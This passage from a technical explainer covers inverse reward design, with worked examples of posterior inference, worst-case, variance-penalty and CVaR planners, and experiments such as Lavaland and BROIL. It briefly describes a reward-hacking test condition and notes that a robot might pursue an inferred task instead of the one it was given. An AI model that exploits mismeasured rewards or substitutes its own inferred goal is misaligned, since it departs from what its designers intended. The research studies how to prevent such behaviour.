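$$\hat Z(w) = \exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_w\big) + \sum_i \exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_i\big),$$

where $\phi_w$ are the counts from planning with $w$ itself. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print the first term without its exponential, apparently a slip.) They found that including this term helped. A likely reason is that a small random sample may contain no behaviour that is good under $w$. The sum would then be too small, and $w$ would look better supported than it is. The sampled counts don't depend on $w$, so the agent can compute them once and reuse them for every candidate, as Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, do.

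The second approximation replaces the sum over stated rewards with a sum over all possible routes $\xi$:

$$Z(w) = \Big(\int \exp\big(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\Big)^{\beta}.$$

This is the formula for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's objective from demonstrations. The agent works out how a robot with the stated reward would behave on the training map, then reasons as though it had watched an expert behave that way $\beta$ times. The more it trusts Alice as a designer, the larger $\beta$ is.

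The approximations can disagree because they compare Alice's choice with different alternatives. In the grass example, both give 0.88. If the map had nine grassy routes instead of one, the calculation over Alice's two possible rewards would still give 0.88, because each reward still leads to either zero or two grass cells. The calculation over routes would give 0.97, because the imagined expert would have passed up nine grassy routes.

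### Reading a reward as people read a sentence

If Alice says that she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she didn't eat them all. The word "some" allows it, but she would then have said "all". Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation, and Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set out the standard model of it:

$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, U(u,w)\big), \qquad P_{\text{listener}}(w \mid u) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid w)\,P(w).$$

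The speaker knows $w$ and picks an utterance $u$ according to its usefulness $U$ to a listener who takes words literally. The pragmatic listener works back from the utterance to what the speaker knew. Inverse reward design has the same structure. The stated reward is the utterance, and a robot that simply maximizes it is the literal listener. Jeon and colleagues bring both under one model of choice, along with several other kinds of human feedback. In their example, a robot is told not to go into the water. It could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have asked for that.

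The comparison also shows a weakness in inverse reward design, which uses a stated reward only as evidence about behaviour on the training map, whereas a sentence can be about things that aren't present. If Alice thinks of lava, has none on her map, and deliberately writes −10 for it, the posterior is still exactly the one in the table. It would be the same if she had typed +10 by mistake.

People probably mean more than that by what they write. Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants act as guides for mushroom-picking tourists, choosing either an instruction to pick a certain mushroom or a description of what some feature was worth. An exaggerated description would sometimes have guided the tourists better, yet participants regularly chose a true one. If designers are like these guides, a number Alice wrote for untested lava is some evidence of her opinion of it. But it is hard to tell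 a considered number from one left over from an earlier draft, and a robot that ignores both at least makes no new mistake.

### Which features the evidence reaches

Lava is the simplest case of a general limit. Evidence about a weight comes only from differences between the behaviours that Alice's possible rewards would have produced in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove part of this by showing that adding a constant to a feature's count on every route leaves the posterior unchanged. Suppose every route on the map crosses exactly three gravel cells. The factor $\exp(3\beta w_{\text{gravel}})$ then appears in the numerator and in each term of the normalizing constant, so it cancels, and the robot has no evidence of whether Alice minds gravel even though it drove over gravel throughout its development.

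Features that always occur together create a different kind of uncertainty. If two sensors agreed about grass throughout training, only the sum of their weights affected any route's value, so the robot can't infer how Alice would divide that sum between them. This matters once the robot encounters something that only one sensor identifies as grass.

Even when a feature varies freely in training, the stated reward may not show how much the designer cares about it. Mindermann and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant whose designer dislikes stopovers and, somewhat less, overnight flights. In training, a nonstop flight for $7 is the best choice, and the assistant picks it once she has put weights on price and stops. Her finished reward shows only that this flight was the best one available. It doesn't show whether she would choose a cheap overnight flight over a more expensive daytime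 one, because no choice in training depended on that preference.

More environments can fill some of these gaps. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each training environment and multiplied the resulting probabilities:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i).$$

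Evidence about a terrain that is missing from one map can then come from another. In tests on grid worlds and a simulated robot arm, people took 51 percent less time on average when they wrote a separate reward for each environment than when they wrote one reward for all of them. The resulting plans had 70 percent less regret (the shortfall in true reward from the best possible plan) in new environments. Dividing the work helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. It made little difference when every map had all five, since the designer still had to balance everything at once. Maps on which few rewards produced the right route were harder for the designer but led to lower regret, presumably because they ruled out more of the wrong rewards.

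The study also provides some evidence that the basic model works when the designers are human. In the grid worlds, treating a single reward written for all the maps as evidence led to lower regret than taking it literally. However, the participants saw the desired route beforehand, so the study tested whether they could express a preference, not whether they had thought of everything. Adding more maps doesn't help with a terrain that appears on none of them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He, 2021) therefore has the system search for environments where the current reward might fail and show them to the designer during development.

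### How far the assumptions hold

The agent has to know which environment the designer had in mind. This is easy when the training map is on file, but designers also imagine situations that they never simulate. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated the effect of a wrong assumption, using mushroom guides who thought only of the patch in front of them. Listeners who believed that the advice was meant for many future patches generalized too far and did worse than listeners who took it literally. Listeners who inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking, along with the rewards, avoided the problem. A wrong assumption did less damage when the advice came from 99 human guides. Literal listeners averaged a reward of 0.79 on future patches, while pragmatic listeners with a fixed assumption about how far ahead the guide was thinking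 averaged 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the assumption. Those who inferred it averaged 0.94. An agent that is unsure which maps Alice used could likewise infer them along with the rewards, but its posterior would be less definite.

Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that if a robot may be mistaken about whether a person is deliberately teaching it, assuming that the person isn't is more robust. Inverse reward design makes the safer assumption that Alice wrote her reward for a robot that would simply follow it.

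The model's assumption that a designer's mistakes are random, with worse rewards less likely, is harder to defend. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write a reward for a small game in which an agent has to drink before it can eat and scores for every step without hunger. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the final rewards led to the best behaviour, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners. Many of the rewards were right in one setting and wrong in another, which supports the premise of inverse reward design.

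But the mistakes had a pattern. Most participants rated how good each situation was in itself, without considering how the ratings would add up over 200 steps. One of them gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. An agent that applied the designer model would conclude that its designer probably wants it to drink endlessly, and a higher $\beta$ would make the agent more certain.

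Shared mistakes also make the agent overconfident when it combines evidence. In the grass example, one stated reward gives odds of 7.4 to 1 that Alice dislikes grass. If the agent treats five such rewards from five similar maps as independent, the odds become about 22,000 to 1. But if the same misconception produced all five, together they provide little more evidence than one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leave systematic errors to later work. A lower $\beta$ partly corrects the overconfidence, but it also makes the agent slower to learn from designers who didn't make the mistake.

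The method also needs the true objective, or something close to it, to be among those the agent considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only weighted sums of features, which can't represent two things being harmless apart but harmful together. Mindermann and colleagues tested an agent that wrongly assumed the true objective had no such interactions. Its posterior became narrow, but its regret in new environments stayed high. This is a problem for a cautious agent, whose caution depends on an accurate measure of its own uncertainty. The colour-coded terrain described earlier, where every permissible objective rewards lava, is an extreme case of this. The linear assumption isn't essential, however. When Mindermann and colleagues allowed for interactions and let the system choose which questions to ask a simulated designer, it learned the more complicated objectives even though the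 designer's answers were all weighted sums.

### What the prior decides

When there is no evidence about a feature, the agent's beliefs about it depend entirely on the prior. In the grass-and-lava example, the average lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximizes its expected reward will treat lava just as it would if it took the stated objective literally. The posterior makes caution possible, but the agent still has to account for the uncertainty when it plans. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so the posterior also excludes any value that the prior excludes.

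A prior can also make evidence about one feature count as evidence about another. In the example, the two weights were independent. Suppose instead that the agent expects people who dislike grass to be more likely to dislike lava, and gives lava's weight a one-half chance of being −10 if grass's weight is −1 and a one-sixth chance if it is +1. The initial probability that lava's weight is −10 is still one third, but it rises to 0.46 after the agent has learned about grass, although no lava has appeared. The link between grass and lava comes entirely from whoever wrote the prior, and if it is wrong, the agent will draw confident conclusions about things it has never seen.

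Choosing the prior is similar to choosing weights for an irreversibility penalty. A symmetrical prior that is equally wide for every unmodeled feature uses no information about people, so it makes the agent as unsure about scratches as about lava. Distinguishing the two requires some knowledge of what people value, but only enough to give the serious possibilities some probability.

### Evidence in the state of the room

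People also leave evidence of what they want without writing anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have been acting for some time. If a vase is still whole in a room that Alice crosses every day, she has probably been walking round it.

The calculation resembles inverse reward design, with the present state $s_0$ in place of the stated reward:

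$$P(s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid w).$$

For each possible set of weights $w$, the agent simulates what Alice might have done over some earlier period and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as it is now. Suppose she could cross by two equally short paths, one of them through the vase. She would never break the vase if she cared about it, but if she didn't, each crossing would have a one in two chance of breaking it. If the agent starts with even odds that she cares, finding the vase intact after one crossing raises the odds to two to one, and finding it intact after ten raises them to about a thousand to one.

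Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, adding the inferred reward to a stated reward that left something out. Their robot avoided the vase, as did one using relative reachability. The two robots behaved differently with a battery-powered toy train. Alice had started with two batteries, one was gone, and the train was still running. Their robot inferred that she wanted it to keep running and gave it the second battery, even though the stated reward was only for reaching a door. The relative reachability robot let the train stop, because using up a battery is irreversible. In another world, the stated reward was zero everywhere, and their robot saw two apples in a basket and kept picking apples. Shah and colleagues doubt whether that is always desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given.

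The result reversed when the vase stood far from any path that Alice would have taken, because it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it. Shah and colleagues' robot gave the vase a weight near zero and walked through it, while the relative reachability robot went around it. This happened partly because Shah and colleagues' robot acted on the single most probable set of weights, so it treated a feature it had learned nothing about as one that didn't matter. An agent that kept the whole posterior would have remained uncertain about this vase, just as Alice's robot is uncertain about lava. When Shah and colleagues' robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because in some of the histories it then considered, she had walked straight past it.

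An agent can therefore learn from this source about features that people could have disturbed in ordinary life and would have disturbed if they hadn't cared. Many household side effects, such as breaking a vase, involve features of this kind, and a designer is likely to forget them because nobody in the house causes them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn this way about features that people did not affect, such as the oxygen in the air.

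The agent also has to know how its world works, so that it can tell what people did from what would have happened anyway. In these experiments, it was also given a hand-written list of features that included broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list and the known dynamics with learned models. The resulting system could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state, but this did not test whether it could learn what to leave alone.

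An agent can combine both kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities if they are independent given the true objective, as Jeon and colleagues show. The stated reward gave odds of 7.4 to 1 that Alice dislikes driving on grass. An untrodden lawn would double those odds if she had an even chance of having crossed it if she didn't mind grass. For lava that appeared on no training map and lies where nobody has ever walked, neither kind of evidence changes the odds, so the agent is left with its prior.

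## Planning for the worst of the plausible objectives

Uncertainty about lava doesn't make a robot careful if it has only its prior to plan with. Suppose it can reach the target in two steps by crossing one lava cell, or in four steps by going around. Each step gives a reward of −1, and lava's true weight is −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability.

| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Lowest |
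|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, across the lava | −12 | −2 | +8 | −2 | −12 |
| Four steps, round the lava | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A robot that maximizes its average reward crosses the lava. A robot that prepares for the lowest score goes round.

Averaging discards the uncertainty because these rewards are weighted sums. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, maximizing expected reward over many possible weights is the same as planning with their mean:

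$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[w]\big)^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

Lava's mean weight is 0 here, and it would still be 0 if the three possibilities were −1,000, 0 and +1,000. The spread of the posterior would affect the plan only if the robot could learn more before committing to it, for example by asking Alice.

Inference can still help a robot that plans with the posterior mean. The planner in Ratner and colleagues' study did this, so its lower regret came from better estimates of the weights, not from caution. A designer who expects untested terrain to be bad on average can also build that into the prior. For example, if the three lava weights have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean is −3, the short route averages −5, and the robot goes around the lava without a special planning rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead changed the rule for choosing routes.

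### One minimum per route or one per step

Their robot draws a set of possible weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ from its posterior and looks for the route that does best under the least favourable of them. The appendix to their paper gives two versions of this worst-case rule. One takes a single minimum for the whole route:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{i}\; w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

The other takes a new minimum at every time step:

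$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_{i}\; w_i^{\top}\phi(s_t).$$

The whole-route rule scores a route using the one sampled objective that gives it the lowest total. The per-step rule instead takes the lowest score for each cell separately, even if no single objective gives all those low scores. The per-step total can therefore never be higher than the whole-route total.

Suppose the robot meets two unfamiliar terrains, ice and ash, and has sampled only two objectives. One gives ice −10 and ash +10, and the other gives ice +10 and ash −10. A route that crosses one cell of each scores 0 under both objectives, so its whole-route minimum is 0. The per-step rule uses the lowest score for each cell, −10 for ice from one objective and −10 for ash from the other, so the route scores −20. If avoiding both terrains adds five steps, the robot crosses them under the whole-route rule and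 takes the detour under the per-step rule.

The better choice depends on whether the two objectives are the only possibilities. If they are, the ice and ash are certain to cancel out, and the detour wastes five steps. But if the posterior also allows both terrains to be bad, the 0 arises only because the robot didn't sample such a case.

Accidents of this kind are common. Suppose the robot samples 50 objectives. The chance that at least one of them puts a given terrain's weight in the worst tenth of its posterior is 99.5 percent. If the weights are independent, the chance that at least one sample does this for two given terrains at once is 39 percent, and for three terrains it is 5 percent. The whole-route rule needs such a sample to account for how bad a route across all the terrains could be, whereas the per-step rule can take each terrain's bad weight from a different sample. Hadfield-Menell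 and colleagues suggest that this is why the per-step rule was substantially more robust in their tests.

The per-step rule is also easier to compute, because the robot can give each cell its lowest score and then plan as usual. If every cell contains exactly one labelled terrain, the result is a single reward function with a pessimistic weight for each terrain. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) describes a similar simplification for a ground robot that learns from demonstrations. The method produces one set of risk-averse weights at the end of training, so the robot avoids terrain with an uncertain weight without planning with many reward functions as it drives.

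When a robot judges a whole route by its least favourable objective, it can't score each cell separately, because which objective is least favourable depends on the rest of the route. Ordinary planning methods rely on such separate scores, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to linear programming as an alternative.

The whole-route rule also gives an odd result if the planner may choose between routes at random and applies the minimum to the expected result. Suppose one path crosses only ice and another only ash, and each has a worst case of −10. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected crossing is half a cell of each, which scores 0 under both objectives. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss above either path, even though the robot will still enter one of the two terrains and the toss makes neither safer.

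### Where to put zero

A less obvious problem with worst-case planning is that the choice can depend on where a feature's scale begins. Suppose a single feature has a weight of either −1 or +2, and two options have feature values of 1 and 0. The worst-case scores are −1 and 0, so the planner picks the second option. If a sensor measured height from a tabletop instead of the floor, it might subtract 1 from both values. The worst-case scores would then be 0 and −2, and the planner would pick the first option.

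| | Feature value | Weight −1 | Weight +2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Second option | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First option, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second option, shifted | −1 | +1 | −2 | −2 |

The worst-case rule picks the second option before the shift and the first option after it, even though the shift doesn't change the world or the difference between the options under any weight. A robot that maximizes expected reward would pick the first option both times, since the mean weight is +0.5. Under the worst-case rule, an option at zero has the same score under every weight, so it wins unless another option beats it under all of them.

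Adding a constant to a feature throughout training leaves the posterior unchanged, so the inference doesn't determine where zero should be. As Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, the differences between options' scores are therefore reliable under each sampled set of weights, but the absolute scores are not. It seems that even perfect inference would not remove the problem, although the thesis suggests it would. In the example, the robot knows the two possible weights exactly, and its choice still flips.

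The remedy is to measure every score against a reference point. For each sampled set of weights, the robot subtracts an amount $c_i$ before it takes the minimum:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_i \big[\, w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi) - c_i \,\big].$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways of setting $c_i$. The simplest is to use the score of the initial state. When the sampled objectives disagree strongly about everything else, the robot then tries to stay where it is. This is usually sensible, but it treats any starting point as acceptable. A robot that starts on lava would score staying there at 0 under every objective. If dirt has a weight of 0, stepping onto it would score +10, 0 or −10 relative to the lava, so the robot would stay in the lava. Irreversibility penalties with a do-nothing baseline similarly treat whatever would happen without the agent's intervention as acceptable.

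Another option is to use the average feature counts from training as the reference. The robot then tries to match what it would have encountered on Alice's map if it had followed her stated reward. Her map contained no lava, so lava always counts as a departure from the reference, and a robot that started on lava would leave it.

The third reference point is a comparison with all the other routes the robot could take:

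$$c_i = \log \int \exp\big(w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi.$$

After this subtraction, a route's score is the logarithm of the probability that a roughly rational robot with weights $w_i$ would choose it. Loosely, this corrects for how much reward is available on the map under each objective, which is a lot if the map is full of lava and the objective rewards lava.

That correction reverses the decision in the opening example. If lava's weight is −10, crossing is 8 worse than going round. If the weight is +10, going round is 12 worse than crossing. The lowest corrected scores are therefore about −8 for the short route and −12 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava. This rule is nearly the same as minimax regret, and it counts a missed opportunity as a loss. With either of the other reference points, a robot starting on ordinary ground would go round. The posterior is the same in all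 three cases, and the robot always plans for the worst, but the reference point changes which outcome counts as the worst.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared all six combinations of the two minimum rules and the three reference points on simple grid maps. The choice of minimum rule mattered most, but the reference point also had a substantial effect, and the training averages did best. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since a robot could usually find a route like the ones it knew. They expect the right choice to vary by situation. If a robot developed on lawns and paths had to work in a warehouse, every route would be far from its training averages, so comparing routes with those averages would be a poor way to tell which one was safe.

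### How many objectives to sample

The number of sampled objectives looks like a technical detail, but it also controls how cautious the robot is. Suppose lava's weight is equally likely to be anything between −10 and +10. The expected minimum of $N$ samples is

$$-10 + \frac{20}{N+1},$$

which is −8 for 9 samples and −9.8 for 99. Drawing more samples would normally just make an estimate more accurate. Here it also makes the robot more pessimistic.

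The number of samples can change what the robot does. Suppose the short route takes two steps and crosses one lava cell, while the detour takes 11 steps. The robot crosses the lava if the lowest sampled weight is above −9. It does so 63 percent of the time with 9 samples, and 0.6 percent of the time with 99. With only 9 samples, two robots with the same posterior can easily behave differently by chance.

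Hadfield-Menell's thesis interprets the minimum over samples as an approximation of value at risk, the score that only a given share of results fall below. On average, the lowest of 9 samples lies at the 10th percentile and the lowest of 99 at the 1st. A designer who picks 99 samples because the computer can handle that many has in effect made the robot plan for the worst one percent of cases.

When the possible weights have a firm lower limit, extra samples eventually make little difference. A bell-shaped posterior has no such limit, so the expected minimum keeps falling as samples are added. If lava's weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected minimum is about −15 for 9 samples, −25 for 99 and −39 for 10,000. The robot's caution then depends on the far tail of the prior, which is probably the part its designer thought about least.

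The worst-case rule also ignores an objective's probability once that objective is in the sample, so the influence of a rare objective depends heavily on the number of samples. Suppose one objective in a thousand makes some terrain catastrophic. A robot that draws 10 samples will miss this objective 99 percent of the time and plan as if it didn't exist, while a robot that draws 5,000 will include it 99 percent of the time and give it the same influence as if it were certain.

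### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the complete method, which combines inference with cautious planning, on grid maps called Lavaland. The robot could move in four directions and had to reach a target. Its training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava, and the map generator favoured layouts in which neighbouring cells were alike. The experimenters measured how often the robot's route touched lava, and compared the cautious robot with one that took the stated reward literally. They ran the cautious robot with each of the two approximations to the normalizing constant.

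In two of the four conditions, the robot had labelled features. One modelled the basic side-effect problem: the robot could detect lava, but the training map gave it no evidence about lava's weight in the reward function. The other modelled reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a measurement that no longer matches what it was supposed to measure. The robot had two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but at test time one registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass.

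A simple version shows why the cautious robot avoids these disputed cells. Suppose a target is worth +1 and grass −0.2, and Alice's stated reward uses only the sensor that mistakes lava for a target. The literal robot scores a lava cell at +1 and will drive to it if it is closer than the real target. The training map gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so the posterior also contains an objective based on the second sensor, which scores lava at −0.2. Under the worst-case rule, lava is therefore worth −0.2, while the real target is worth +1 because both objectives give it that score, so the cautious robot heads for the target.

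In both labelled conditions, the cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one. The published bar charts don't print values, but their axes run to 40 percent of runs for the labelled conditions and 80 percent for the unlabelled ones. Earlier the same year, Hadfield-Menell's lecture *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presented an early version of the experiment, in which the share of runs that touched lava ranged from 1 to 68 percent across methods and conditions. If lava made up 5 percent of cells, a ten-cell route chosen without regard to it would touch it on about 40 percent of maps if the lava were scattered at random, and on fewer if it were clumped. A share well above that suggests that something drew the robot to the lava.

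### When nobody has labelled the lava

The other two conditions used the more realistic case described earlier, in which the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers per cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depended on the terrain. In the raw-observation condition, the stated reward came from a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. In the classifier condition, a program first sorted each cell into one of those three types, and the stated reward gave each type its usual score.

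A robot can avoid a type of terrain that it can't identify. Suppose each cell produces two numbers instead of 50, and that dirt gives (1, 0) and lava gives (1, 3). Formulas with weights of (0.1, −2), (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 2) all score dirt at 0.1, so no amount of driving on dirt can distinguish them. They score lava at −5.9, 0.1 and 6.1. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, −5.9, so the robot avoids the lava.

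Formulas can easily disagree like this when each cell has 50 numbers. The average readings for three familiar terrains fix the weights in at most three directions, leaving at least 47 in which they can vary. Unless lava's average reading is a combination of the other three, some formula that fits the familiar terrains will give lava a very low score.

The earlier example with red, green and yellow terrain leaves no such room, and more samples wouldn't help, because a linear reward over colours can't express the objective Alice has in mind.

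In the raw-observation condition, the results roughly matched those with labelled features. The classifier condition was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier has to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. If it chooses these labels at random on a 100-cell map with five lava cells, there is an 87 percent chance that it labels at least one of them as a target. The literal robot, which already had no reason to avoid lava, then has a reason to drive into it.

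The classifier also makes the inference harder. Alice's reward applies to the classifier's output, but the robot reasons about linear formulas over the raw numbers. It has to find a formula that reproduces the behaviour her reward led to and work out how uncertain that formula is. Finding the formula is considerably easier when her reward is itself a linear formula over the raw numbers. The classifier condition is closer to how engineers often build robots, with a perception system that feeds a planner, so its weaker result matters more than its place in the experiment suggests.

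### What the Lavaland results support

The experiment changed the inference and the planning rule together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The earlier arithmetic partly separates their effects. A robot with a symmetrical prior would treat lava as neutral without the worst-case rule. If it instead planned for the worst under its prior, without the inference, it would avoid lava but have just as much reason to avoid dirt and grass, which would leave it nowhere to drive. The robot needs the inference to learn which terrain it needn't avoid.

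The experimenters chose their planner by comparing six planning methods on the two labelled conditions, then ran the full experiment on those same conditions. This makes the labelled results look somewhat better than they would on a new problem. The unlabelled conditions played no part in the choice, so they are the cleaner test.

The measure is a bigger concern because it counts only contact with lava. A robot that started outside the lava and never moved would get a perfect score. The experiment didn't measure how often the robots reached the target or how much longer their routes became, so it shows that the cautious robot avoids the unfamiliar terrain but not how much this hinders it in reaching the target.

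### Subtracting the variance instead

A later test did measure the cost. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, used 12-by-12 grids in which a robot started with no evidence about the weights and learned them by asking a simulated designer to compare reward functions. The study compared two kinds of cautious planner. One gave each cell the lowest reward among 10 or 100 sampled weights, which is the per-step rule. The other gave each cell its mean reward minus a penalty for disagreement:

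$$\text{mean reward} - k \times \text{variance of the reward},$$

with $k$ set to 1 or 100. Liampas recorded each planner's regret under the true reward, and also how much the reward for its routes varied across the posterior.

In this setting, the variance penalty with $k = 1$ had the best combination of low regret and low variance, and it reached the best possible behaviour soonest. It took more predictable routes throughout than a planner that maximized expected reward, but earned much less reward while the weights were still unclear. Most of this loss disappeared once the robot was nearly sure of the weights, which was also when the expected-reward planner became optimal.

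In another run, Liampas introduced features in stages, so the robot encountered unfamiliar ones in each new group of maps. While the robot was very uncertain, the variance across the posterior was almost half as large for the cautious planner as for the expected-reward planner. This is the study's closest test of the question examined in Lavaland, and the result is in the same direction. However, variance across the posterior measures how exposed the robot is to its own uncertainty, not how much harm it does.

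This comparison doesn't establish that variance penalties are better than worst-case planning in general. Variance was one of the two measures, which favours a planner built to reduce it. The worst-case planners also used each cell's lowest reward without the reference point that made a substantial difference in Lavaland.

The best value of $k$ also depends on the units of reward. With lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, the variance is about 67, so with $k = 1$ the short route in the opening example scores about −69 and the robot takes the detour. If the designer divides every reward by 100, the variance shrinks by a factor of 10,000. The short route then scores about −0.027 and the detour −0.04, so the robot crosses the lava. A worst-case planner makes the same choice in both units.

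Liampas warns that a large variance penalty can make a robot choose a plan it knows to be harmful. Suppose one plan is worth +4 or +6, with equal probability, and another is certain to be worth −5. With $k = 100$, the first plan scores 5 − 100 = −95 and the second scores −5, so the robot chooses the certain loss. The worst-case rule avoids this problem because a plan that is better under every sampled objective also has the higher minimum.

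Both kinds of planner could still be too cautious. On the sample maps Liampas shows, the worst-case planner with 100 samples and the variance planner with $k = 100$ both tended to stay near the start, because the uncertainty outweighed anything they could gain by leaving. Liampas calls this "blindness to success".

### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their robot, which avoids an unexpected pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava. If the posterior for a new object's value runs from −10 to +10, the worst-case rule uses only the −10, even though the object could be worth +10. A robot with no evidence to distinguish gold from lava must treat them alike, so any rule that keeps it out of all unfamiliar lava will also keep it away from unfamiliar gold.

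This caution may be justified when bad surprises are more common or more serious than good ones, as Amodei and colleagues argue they are for side effects. It is harder to justify when the robot does have evidence. Suppose an object is worth +100 with a probability of 99 percent and −1 otherwise, and picking it up carries no other penalty. If the robot samples 100 objectives, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them values the object at −1. The robot will then leave the object alone, giving up an expected gain of about 99 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

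Most unfamiliar things are neither dangerous like lava nor valuable like gold. A robot developed on dirt and grass may come to a gravel path, and if its prior for gravel is the same as for lava, it will make the same detour. If the gravel runs across the whole garden and the robot uses its starting point as the reference, it will stay at the gate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot to need its posterior to decide what to ask the designer, and one answer from Alice would be enough to settle the question about gravel.

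## Rules less strict than the worst case

A worst-case planner won't pick up an object that is almost certainly worth +100 if one in a hundred sampled objectives assigns it a value of −1. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) similarly criticize purely adversarial planners for completely avoiding a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava. A self-driving car should slow down or change lanes when it detects an unknown object on the road, but a vacuuming robot risks less when it comes to an unfamiliar floor pattern. Brown and colleagues therefore let the user set the degree of caution.

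### Averaging over the bad cases

Their method, BROIL, gives a policy $\pi$ the score

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big].$$

In the simplest version, $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the total reward the policy would earn if $R$ were the true objective. The first term averages this over the posterior. The second is the tail average, or conditional value at risk, the mean over only the worst $1-\alpha$ of the posterior (the worst 5 percent when $\alpha = 0.95$). At $\lambda = 1$ the agent maximizes expected reward, and at $\lambda = 0$ it maximizes only the tail average.

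In the earlier lava example, the short route scored −12, −2 or +8 with equal probability and the detour always scored −4. If the tail is the worst third, the short route's score is $-2\lambda - 12(1-\lambda)$, so the robot crosses the lava only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8. For the object worth +100 with 99 percent probability, one-fifth of the worst 5 percent of cases score −1 and the rest score +100. Their mean is about 80, so the robot picks the object up even at $\lambda = 0$. It would leave the object alone only if the designer narrowed the tail to about the worst 1 percent.

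With the tail average, caution also no longer depends on computing power, since extra samples only make the estimate more accurate. For a normal posterior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the average of the worst 5 percent is −20.6.

If the agent knows nothing about a feature, its prior determines both terms. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, each unit of the feature carries a penalty of about $2.06\,(1-\lambda)$ standard deviations. Raising $\lambda$ shortens the detours the robot will accept round unfamiliar terrain but doesn't help it distinguish lava from gravel.

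A percentile is easier to explain than a tail average, but it ignores how bad the outcomes are beyond the cutoff, and optimizing a policy for it is computationally intractable in general. The tail average can be optimized with a linear program, which Brown and colleagues could solve for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

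Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory's machines, which age in four stages. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. They sampled 2,000 reward functions from a prior and used the worst 1 percent as the tail. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent never replaced anything. At $\lambda = 0$ it always replaced parts in the last stage and randomized between replacing them and doing nothing in the two stages before it. A small loss of expected reward brought a large improvement in the tail. Randomizing makes sense for a factory with many machines, where it amounts to repairing some of them, but for a single machine it has the same flaw as the coin toss between ice and ash.

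In the second experiment, one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells suggested that the demonstrator preferred white, but didn't show by how much or what to do from the far corner. With 2,000 posterior samples and a 5 percent tail, the agent that considered only the tail still crossed a red cell. Some of the sampled objectives penalized white cells heavily and red ones only slightly more, so under those objectives a long detour over white cells was worse than crossing a red one.

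A different version of $\psi$ subtracts what the demonstrator's behaviour would have earned under the same objective. Because the demonstrator had visited only white cells, entering a red cell now counted as a departure from that behaviour, and at $\lambda = 0$ the agent avoided red entirely. It took more shortcuts as $\lambda$ rose, and its policy changed at about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. As in Lavaland, the choice of reference point affected the agent's behaviour as much as its degree of caution did.

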